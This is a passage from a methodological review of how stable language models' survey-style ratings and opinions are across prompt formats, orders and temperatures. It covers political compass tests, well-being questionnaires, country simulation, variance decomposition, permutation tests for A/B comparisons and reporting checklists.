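| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.005 |

The figures for answer order are suspiciously low. The share of correct answers can't be higher than the share of the most common answer, so a value of 0.485 means the models got fewer than half of the factual questions right when the order changed. Perhaps they did, but the program may have compared the letters of the answers instead of their content. In that case, a model that always chose the same answer would look inconsistent, because the answer's letter changes with its position. The paper explains how the program translated new labels back to the original answers, but for reordered answers it says only that the program kept track of the correct one.

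Without that row, the averages are 0.910 and 0.863, so opinions are still less stable, by about five percentage points. Part of this difference may come from the scale. Changing from "agree" to "strongly agree" is a much smaller change than switching from one capital city to another, but both count as a changed answer. Models may also be more certain of the factual answers, in which case opinions would be no less stable than facts that a model barely knows.

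The pattern also does not hold for every model. In the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, the type of prompt change had a larger effect on each set of opinion questions than on any factual test. For Qwen, the effect was largest on ARC, a test of school science. The paper's summary table for all the models does not show this exception because it repeats the values for Gemma.

#### A changed prompt or a changed question?

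Someone could defend premise 2 by saying that rewording a question may change its meaning. If a model's rating of gun control changes with the framing, the change may be a sensible response to a new emphasis. The two ratings would then be consistent, just as a person can consistently support background checks and oppose a ban.

This explains some of the evidence well. In the 2023 ChatGPT experiment, the errors in the ratings of political parties grew sharply when the prompt left out the respondent's politics, as they should if the model was using that information. But Kamal and colleagues found that changes to formatting, such as spaces and separators, had larger effects than synonyms and paraphrases, even though they don't change a question's meaning. For opinions, C was 0.933 with synonyms and 0.888 with paraphrases, but only 0.771 with new labels and 0.743 with new formatting. This suggests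 that changes in meaning are not the main cause of instability.

#### People also respond to the format

People's answers also depend on the format, and we don't conclude from this that people have no opinions. So it would be unfair to demand that a model give identical ratings in every set-up.

A model that simulates people should react to the format as people do, but none of the nine models that Tjuatja and colleagues tested did so consistently. The models in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) did not share people's tendency to agree. They tended to answer "no" in English, German and Polish, whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. Correcting the models' answers for a human tendency to agree would make them worse.

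### Does a forced answer reveal an opinion?

Premise 3 needs separate evidence, because even a perfectly stable rating may reflect only how a model fills in questionnaires. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, using the Political Compass Test. The test has 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned", each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. The answers place a respondent on a left–right axis and a libertarian–authoritarian axis. Ten of the 12 earlier studies that gave this test to language models used prompts that pushed the models to pick one of the four answers.

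Röttger and colleagues first left out that push. Four of the ten models, three GPT models and the open model Zephyr, gave no valid answers. A Mistral model gave the most, with valid answers to 76 per cent of the statements. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 95 stressed that the model couldn't express an opinion, 63 presented arguments for both sides, and only six refused to answer.

Röttger and colleagues then tried stronger instructions, including one in which the user would lose their job if the model didn't choose. This made GPT-3.5 answer most questions and made the Llama 2 models stop answering, while GPT-4 rarely gave a valid answer under any of the instructions. The models' answers changed again when they could reply in open text. The researchers argue that if a model chooses an answer only under pressure, that answer is poor evidence of its political values.

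Forced choices aren't useless, since they can bring out a weak preference that a person or model would otherwise keep to a neutral answer. But then the preference should at least survive a change of wording. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model ten versions of the opening question, such as "What is your view" instead of "What is your opinion". In at least one version, GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral on 14. These are the largest differences in their overall positions:

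| Model | Wording | Left (−) to right (+) | Libertarian (−) to authoritarian (+) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Asks for its "perspective" | −3.6 | −5.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Asks how it "perceives" the statement | −6.0 | −3.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | Asks how it "perceives" the statement | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | Asks it to "state" its opinion | −3.2 | −4.4 |

For each model, the two positions are further apart than those the test's website gave Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Yet both models stayed on the libertarian left under all ten wordings. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) also cites research in which models' political leanings kept the same direction across different questionnaires. The claim that these models lean left when they have to choose is therefore much better supported than any exact pair of coordinates. These results don't establish that the models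 lean left when they are free not to choose, and GPT-4 usually took no side on these statements.

These models were from 2023, but the set-up also changed the conclusion for GPT-4o, a later model. Mazeika and colleagues had reported, based on forced choices between two outcomes, that GPT-4o valued the lives of people from some countries more than others. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell had GPT-4o compare lives from 11 countries. It again preferred some countries to others on a four-point scale without a neutral answer, but chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale that had one.

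Khan and colleagues conclude that the first result comes from the form of the question. That may go too far, because a model that says it has no preference could still favour one country whenever it has to decide, and it could have learned the neutral answer in training. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings, whereas Mazeika and colleagues fitted mathematical curves to the choices. Still, the two scales don't support the same description of GPT-4o, and the original study's claim of "deeply ingrained biases" would need evidence from decisions outside the questionnaire.

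### Coherent answers that change with the prompt

Psychologists often check whether a respondent answers related items consistently, but in a model such coherence may not indicate a lasting property. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, tested both coherence and stability with a questionnaire on psychological well-being. They adapted 42 items by Carol Ryff on subjects such as autonomy and purpose in life. Each item had its own prompt and a scale from 1 to 7, and half of the items were reversed. Totals range from 42 to 294, with higher totals indicating greater well-being.

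Three Claude models and Hermes 3, an open model based on Llama, completed the questionnaire about 20 times per prompt at a temperature of 0.7. The researchers then added different instructions to the prompt. These are the mean totals:

| Addition to the prompt | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 3.7 | Hermes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 178 | 170 | 210 | 161 |
| Put the reply in a code block | 204 | 191 | 213 | 165 |
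| End sentences with a mathematical symbol | 194 | 172 | 194 | 173 |
| Put a flower emoji after every word | 199 | 175 | Too few answers | 183 |
| Also judge a dialogue about self-doubt | 199 | 202 | 253 | 167 |
| Assume a dislike of cats | 195 | 198 | 236 | 155 |

Totals varied little with any one prompt (standard deviations were between 3 and 12), but a model's mean total differed by up to 59 points between prompts. Two of the additions to the prompt may have changed more than the format, because judging a dialogue is a second task and disliking cats is a small change of character. Adding a code block changes only the format, and it raised Opus 4's total by 26 points, more than any other addition.

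The answers also passed a test of coherence in nearly every run. Tagliabue and Dung counted a run as coherent if the ratings had a standard deviation below 2 in at least four of the questionnaire's six parts. This is a lenient test, because completely random ratings from 1 to 7 have a standard deviation of exactly 2. A model that answers 4 to all 42 questions passes with a standard deviation of 0 and a total of 168. With the original prompt, three of the four models had totals within ten points of 168, so some of their coherence may come from neutral answers. Tagliabue and Dung warn that models trained to express uncertainty may favour the middle of the scale.

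Sonnet 3.7's total of 253 averages 6 out of 7 in the direction of well-being, so neutral answers can't explain it. That profile was coherent in 92 per cent of runs, and so was the much lower-scoring profile from the original prompt. A model can therefore describe itself consistently in 42 separate prompts and give a different, equally consistent description after an irrelevant change. Tagliabue and Dung conclude that the questionnaire doesn't measure one stable state of welfare.

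Temperature had a smaller effect. All four models had higher totals in a single run at a temperature of 0 than on average at 0.7. For the three Claude models, the difference was only 4 to 5 points, about one standard deviation or less. Their averages at 0.7 were also closer to the midpoint of 168, which fits the general tendency of higher temperatures to move ratings towards the middle.

Another of their experiments gives premise 3 more support. The researchers asked the Claude models what they would like to talk about, and then let them explore four virtual rooms with letters to read. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks or criticism. Opus 4 took 42 per cent of its letters from the favourite room, Sonnet 4 took 55 per cent and Sonnet 3.7 took 26 per cent, compared with 25 per cent by chance. When entering the room with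 criticism earned ten times as many coins as entering the favourite one, the shares fell to 33 per cent for Opus 4 and 25 per cent for Sonnet 4. For the two newer models, what they said they liked predicted what they chose, at least until other rewards competed with it. Checking whether a questionnaire's answers are coherent can't provide this kind of evidence, because it only compares answers with other answers.

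### Can a model stand in for a country?

The other version of premise 3 is that a model's ratings reflect the opinions of a human group. A model may appear to match a group just because both have evenly spread answers, as in the census experiment. Khan and colleagues instead tested whether the match holds when the format changes. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions with survey results from 15 countries. With all answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114. Reversing the answer options, or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number, often moved a model's ratings by more than that. So a model that seems to share one country's values could appear closer to another's after a change unrelated to values.

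The models were also told to answer as people from each country. The average distance between a model's answers and a country's was 6.1 times the average distance between two countries. The ratio was still 1.9 with a prompt that software had optimised on half of the questions. On this measure, a researcher who wanted to know what Nigerians think would do better to ask people in almost any of the other countries than a model.

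This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the answers were generated at a temperature of 0, and Libovický found that such answers can be much further from a country's averages than sampled ones. The difference between the two prompts also shows how much the result depends on the method. Khan and colleagues still see some value in surveys of models, and they accept that stable cultural preferences may exist in narrower circumstances.

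### When only one format matters

A company that uses a model for one task, with one fixed prompt, may not care how the model would answer in other formats. It doesn't need premise 2, as long as it limits its conclusion to that prompt. Röttger and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers test models in the way people are likely to use them, and make claims about that use instead of about a model's values in general.

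This is a strong defence of testing a finished product but a weak one of questionnaires, since few people talk to a chatbot in numbered statements. Small differences in format can matter even within one task. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, models compared job applicants' cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. When the models had to give reasons before their rating, the average preference between letters with a long-term and a short-term outlook moved by 0.77, on a scale from −1 to 1. For letters that differed in their attitude to hierarchy, it moved by only 0.015. A company that tested its hiring tool without explanations and later added them for transparency would have to test it again.

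The same prompt can also produce different ratings when the model changes. The political scientists ran the same prompt on ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo in April, June and July 2023. The June ratings were slightly less extreme than the April ones, though the difference could be due to chance. OpenAI then updated the model on 25 June. In July, the coldest ratings were warmer and the warmest were colder, so the simulated Americans had become noticeably less hostile to one another within three months, although the real people they were supposed to represent had not changed.

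## Separating the effect of the prompt from sampling noise

A researcher who sends a model the same prompt 1,000 times learns precisely how the model answers that prompt. Those ratings don't show how it would answer an equally reasonable prompt with different labels or wording. Most researchers, however, want to draw conclusions about the model itself or the people it simulates.

### Format variance and sampling variance

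Suppose a researcher writes F equivalent formats and draws n ratings with each. Every rating then has three parts:

rating = overall mean + effect of the format + random variation in the draw

The format variance is the variance of the second part between formats. The sampling variance is the variance of the third part between repeated draws from one prompt. If the parts are independent, the mean of all F × n ratings has a variance of

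format variance / F + sampling variance / (F × n)

Extra draws per format shrink only the second term. The next table applies the formula to 100 calls, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between formats and 0.8 between draws.

| Formats | Draws per format | Variance of the mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.2500 + 0.0064 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.0500 + 0.0064 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.0125 + 0.0064 | 0.14 |
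| 100 | 1 | 0.0025 + 0.0064 | 0.09 |

A researcher who uses only one format cannot calculate the standard error of 0.51. The standard error calculated from the 100 ratings is 0.8 / √100 = 0.08, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about ±0.16. If many researchers each chose one format at random and calculated such an interval, only 24 per cent of the intervals would contain the overall mean. This would fall to 8 per cent if each researcher collected 1,000 ratings instead of 100.

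In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found the same problem in real data. Three models, each given five wordings of the instructions, judged 4,676 pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. Messing then simulated studies that used one judge and one wording, and checked how often their 95 per cent intervals contained the average over all 15 combinations of judge and wording. The rate was reasonable with 100 pairs but fell to 78 per cent with 2,000, because the intervals narrowed around the result for a single combination.

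A simple way to get a valid standard error is to calculate the mean rating for each format and divide the standard deviation of these means by √F. In the design with 20 formats and 5 draws, the format means have a variance of 0.25 + 0.64 / 5 = 0.378, which gives a standard error of 0.14 without separating the two variances. To estimate the format variance, the researcher has to subtract the sampling variance divided by n from the variance of the format means. Otherwise the formats appear to differ more than they do, with a standard deviation of 0.61 instead of 0.5. Even if the format had no effect, the means of five draws would have a standard deviation of 0.36.

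One draw from each of 100 formats gives the smallest standard error but doesn't separate variation between formats from sampling noise. Writing 100 equivalent prompts is also hard. Two to five draws per format are a sensible compromise for instruction-tuned models, whose ratings often vary little between draws. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) collected 200 ratings for each description of a person or situation and found that tuned models' ratings varied less than people's.

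### Which formats belong in the sample

The formula assumes that the formats are a fair sample of all equivalent prompts. If the 20 prompts differ only in their synonyms, the sample leaves out the changes in labels and spacing that had larger effects in Kamal and colleagues' experiment, so the standard error is too small. If all 20 list the answers from disagreement to agreement, they may share a position bias that shifts the average rating without increasing the standard error.

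A sample of prompts can also include some that aren't equivalent. When Messing tested models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, with four prompts, accuracy ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 per cent, and the prompts accounted for 2.7 per cent of the variance in the estimated score. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so the software cut off many replies before they reached an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance to 70 per cent.

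Messing therefore requires that all versions have the same task, content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. By this rule, a single item and a partly completed questionnaire are different measurements, so an average of GPT-3's security scores from the two layouts, for example, would describe neither layout. Messing treats temperature similarly, as a setting the researcher chooses, and recommends reporting how the result changes with it.

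A small sample of formats also gives a poor estimate of the format variance. If format effects follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation between formats could plausibly be anything from half to six times an estimate from three formats, compared with about 0.8 to 1.5 times an estimate from 20. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three prompting strategies as a sample of all common ones, so its conclusion that prompts contribute little variance calls for caution.

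Prompts sometimes matter very little. On AILuminate, a test of whether chatbot replies are safe, Messing found that the wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than half a per cent of the variance, compared with 44 per cent for the choice of judge. A further 12 per cent came from the same wordings affecting judges differently. MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, paid Messing's salary for this work. A small pilot study with several prompts and models can show where extra calls would help most.

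### Averaging over wordings to rank articles

Averaging over prompts can also make the ratings more useful. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) tested this on 2,780 journal articles that a researcher had scored for quality, nearly always in whole numbers from 1 to 4. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, scored each article from its title and abstract, ten times with each of 58 similar prompts. Within one group of prompts that differed in wording but not in meaning, the rank correlation with the researcher's scores ranged from 0.176 to 0.279.

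Averaging the scores from equivalent prompts improved the ranking, probably because Gemma gave almost every article the same score. In one run, 2,643 of the 2,780 articles got a 3, and repeating an identical prompt mostly produced the same score again. Different wordings can produce more varied scores. If one article gets nine 3s and a 4, and another gets eight 3s and two 2s, their averages of 3.1 and 2.8 separate them even though both most often got a 3. Telling Gemma that it could give fractional scores also tended to help.

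The best wording depended on the model. Prompts that worked well for Gemma tended to work badly for a small ChatGPT model, and the choice of prompt made little difference for two reasoning models. The best prompt for one model therefore may not work well for another, but the paper recommends averaging for all six models it tested. The correlations are low in any case, and the human scores are an imperfect standard because they come from one person.

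### Comparing two versions of a survey

Researchers and companies also use simulated people to compare two versions of a question or an advertisement. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, found that in such comparisons standard statistical tests often show a difference where there is none. Their example tests whether simulated shoppers prefer sneakers or boots. The shoppers read a customer's remark, such as "I'd like to buy a pair of sneakers", and answer yes or no when asked if they would be interested in the product. Each remark has several paraphrases, and each shopper answers each paraphrase several times at a temperature of 1.

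Researchers often use the sign test for such data. For each shopper, they check which product got more yes answers. If there is no general preference, the number of shoppers who favour sneakers should behave like the number of heads in coin tosses. If 35 of 50 shoppers favour sneakers, the p-value is about 0.007. This is the probability of a result at least this uneven if there is no general preference.

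However, the shoppers' answers are not independent like coin tosses, because all the shoppers read the same paraphrases. If the word "trainers" makes the model say yes more often, many shoppers' answers will shift towards yes together. Helm and Priebe estimated that between 9 and 48 per cent of the variance due to wording was common to all shoppers, depending on the model. Fifty shoppers therefore provide much less evidence than 50 coin tosses.

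Their alternative is a permutation test, which treats the paraphrases as the independent observations:

1. Pair each sneaker paraphrase with a boot paraphrase. For each pair, calculate the share of yes answers for sneakers minus the share for boots, over all shoppers and repetitions.
2. Average these differences. This average is the test statistic.
3. Reverse the signs of randomly chosen differences and calculate the average again. Repeat this many times. Without a real preference, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative.
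4. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the real one.

Suppose six pairs give differences of 10, 6, −2, 8, −4 and 12 percentage points, with an average of 5. Of the 64 possible combinations of signs, 10 give an average at least 5 points from zero. The p-value is 10/64, or about 0.16, so the evidence for a preference is weak, even if 35 of the 50 shoppers lean towards sneakers.

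To measure how often each test gives a false alarm, Helm and Priebe divided 50 sneaker paraphrases into two groups and compared the groups. At the usual threshold of 0.05, a valid test should find a difference in about 5 per cent of such comparisons. With 50 shoppers, the sign test found a difference in 31 to 72 per cent of them, depending on the model and the number of paraphrases and repetitions. The permutation test found a difference in 2 to 8 per cent. These figures cover nine Mistral and Qwen models and exclude a tenth model, whose answer was always yes.

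The test needs enough paraphrases to form at least six pairs. With five pairs there are only 32 combinations of signs, and the real combination and its mirror image always count, so an exact p-value can't be lower than 2/32, or 0.0625. Even a very large difference would then miss the 0.05 threshold, unless the random selection of combinations happened to give a slightly lower value. This contradicts the paper's claim that, with enough simulated people, the test will detect any real difference regardless of the number of paraphrases.

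Using more paraphrases also helped more than repeating each one more often. With 50 shoppers and 100 answers per shopper for each product, the test detected Mistral 14B's preference in 49 per cent of samples when the researchers used 5 paraphrases 20 times each, and in every sample when they used 20 paraphrases 5 times each.

Researchers can also reduce the problem by using the same sentences for both products. In the paper's equations, the two products have identical wording effects, which would cancel out in the difference. In the experiment, the two products had different paraphrases, so the effects did not cancel.

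### How temperature can hide an order effect

When a model changes its answer after the options are reordered, it might have done so even if the order had stayed the same. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) therefore compared answers across different orders with answers from repeated runs of a single order. They tested 18 models that accept both images and text, using questions with correct answers rather than rating questions, but reordering the options raises the same problem for both.

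The researchers presented each question in six orders and calculated the flip rate, the share of questions for which the six answers were not all the same. It averaged 13.4 per cent over five kinds of reordering even for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also gave two Gemini models the same order six times, and some answers changed even at a temperature of 0. Subtracting this second flip rate from the first leaves the excess due to order. A separate measure, the accuracy swing, shows how much the share of correct answers varies with the order, after a correction for random variation. These are the results for the order of the answer options:

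| Measure | Gemini 3 Flash, T = 0 | Flash, average of T = 0.7 and 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, T = 0 | Pro, average of T = 0.7 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess flip rate | 0.049 | 0.022 | 0.052 | 0.017 |
| Accuracy swing | 0.173 | 0.141 | 0.134 | 0.102 |

A higher temperature reduced the order effect by more than half when measured by the excess flip rate, but by about a fifth to a quarter when measured by the accuracy swing.

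The excess flip rate falls partly because each question can count as changed only once. Suppose the order changes the answers to 5 per cent of questions at every temperature, and random variation independently changes the answers to a share s. The flip rate across orders is then s + 0.05 × (1 − s), and subtracting s leaves an excess of 0.05 × (1 − s). This excess is 4.9 percentage points when s is 2 per cent but only 2.2 points when s is 56 per cent, although the order has the same effect in both cases. The accuracy swing is less affected by random variation, probably because random changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right largely cancel out.

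Masking may not explain the whole decrease, because the accuracy swing fell too. A higher temperature moves the probabilities under every order closer to uniform, and therefore closer to one another.

### Four sources of disagreement in judges

Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, separated prompt effects, order effects and random variation in models that choose the better of two replies. They combined every prompt with both orders of the replies and repeated each combination. Their measure of total disagreement is the probability that two verdicts differ when each comes from a randomly chosen prompt and order. It has four parts:

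total disagreement = prompt + order + interaction + call

The prompt part comes from different wordings leading to different verdicts. The order part comes from a preference for the first or second reply, and the interaction part comes from that preference changing with the wording. The call part is the probability that two calls with the same input give different verdicts.

Suppose two judges each choose reply A half the time. The first chooses at random with every prompt, while the second always chooses A with half of the prompts and always chooses B with the rest. Total disagreement is 0.5 for both, but it comes entirely from sampling noise for the first judge and entirely from the choice of prompt for the second. A test that repeated a single prompt would make the second judge look perfectly reliable.

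With few repetitions, random variation makes prompts look different when they are not, as it did with the format means above. For K prompts and R calls per combination, this inflates the prompt part by an average of

[(K − 1) / (2 × K × R)] × call part

A simple calculation inflates the estimated effect of the prompt because it counts each verdict's agreement with itself. Feng and colleagues correct for this by comparing verdicts only between different calls. They checked the correction using identical prompts labeled as different, so the true effect was zero. With two calls per combination, the estimate for a Qwen model was 0.041 before the correction and −0.005 after it.

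The correction also changed what the researchers could see when they lowered the temperature. These are the results for Qwen 3.6 27B, with 40 pairs of replies, 48 prompts and four calls per combination:

| Part of the disagreement | T = 1 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Call | 0.354 | 0.006 |
| Order | 0.055 | 0.178 |
| Prompt, corrected | 0.011 | 0.054 |
| Prompt, uncorrected | 0.055 | 0.055 |

At a temperature of 0, Qwen almost always repeated its verdict when given the same prompt, but the prompt's wording affected the verdict nearly five times as much as at the higher temperature. The uncorrected figure for the prompt effect stayed the same because the inflation from sampling noise shrank by as much as the real effect grew. Gemma 4 31B changed in the same direction, but less.

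The temperature formula explains how lowering the temperature can turn a small difference between wordings into a complete reversal. Suppose that at T = 1 a model chooses reply A with a probability of 0.73 under one wording and 0.27 under another. With greedy decoding (T = 0), it always chooses A under the first wording and never under the second. Getting the same rating ten times at a temperature of 0 therefore shows that the rating is repeatable, but this may be the temperature at which the wording matters most.

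Gemma 4's verdicts were less repeatable when it reasoned first. The variation between repeated calls with the same prompt rose from 0.013 to 0.093, so a reasoning model may need more calls per prompt.

### Biases that averaging cannot remove

Averaging over formats removes only effects that differ between the formats and cancel out. In the study of journal articles, the researcher gave a score of 1 to about 1 per cent of the articles. Gemma never gave that score in more than 1.6 million requests, so no average of its scores can be lower than 2.

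Reversing the scale does not remove a preference for the middle answer. If every format shows the model a whole personality test, the average across formats will contain the same shift towards desirable answers that Salecha and colleagues found. If every format uses a temperature of 0.2, each format's mean will move towards its most likely answer. Detecting these errors requires comparing the ratings with something outside the set of formats, such as human ratings or ratings from a different layout.

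### What a study needs to report

In July 2026, the journal *Nature Human Behaviour* published *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026). According to GUIDE-LLM's *Expert panel* page, 80 researchers from fields including psychology, economics and computer science developed the checklist. For a study of ratings, the following details matter most:

| What to report | Why others need it |
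|---|---|
| Exact model version, provider and dates of the calls | A model can change while its name stays the same |
| Full text of every prompt, including the system prompt and any earlier answers | Spacing and separators can change a rating |
| Labels, answer orders and number of scale points | Each can move the mean |
| Temperature, top-p and reasoning setting, and whether the service accepted them | Some services ignore settings without an error |
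| Method of reading off the rating, and the share of unusable replies | Discarded replies can bias the remaining ones |
| Number of formats, draws per format, and the standard deviation between and within formats | The standard error depends on all four |
| How the researchers chose the prompts, including any they tried and dropped | With as many options as Cummins's 252 configurations, a selected result can be misleading |

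Researchers don't fully agree on which details to report. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed 89 people, of whom 82 per cent stressed the exact model version and 69 per cent considered the full prompt essential. The temperature is also hard to interpret without the model's name. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) used a temperature of 0.5 for models from four companies and warns that the same setting may not produce the same amount of randomness in each.

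*Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) is a good example of detailed reporting because it gives the model identifiers, a temperature of 0.7, a limit of 256 tokens per reply and 50 draws for each combination of conditions, each in a new conversation with its own random seed. The researchers chose 50 draws after a pilot study, aiming for a standard error of at most 0.15 points on the loneliness scale. This standard error measures only the randomness of the models' answers, not how much another system prompt would change the result. The services didn't disclose which dated version of each model they were running, so other researchers may be unable to repeat the calls exactly. They can still recalculate the format and sampling variance if a study publishes every rating with its prompt.
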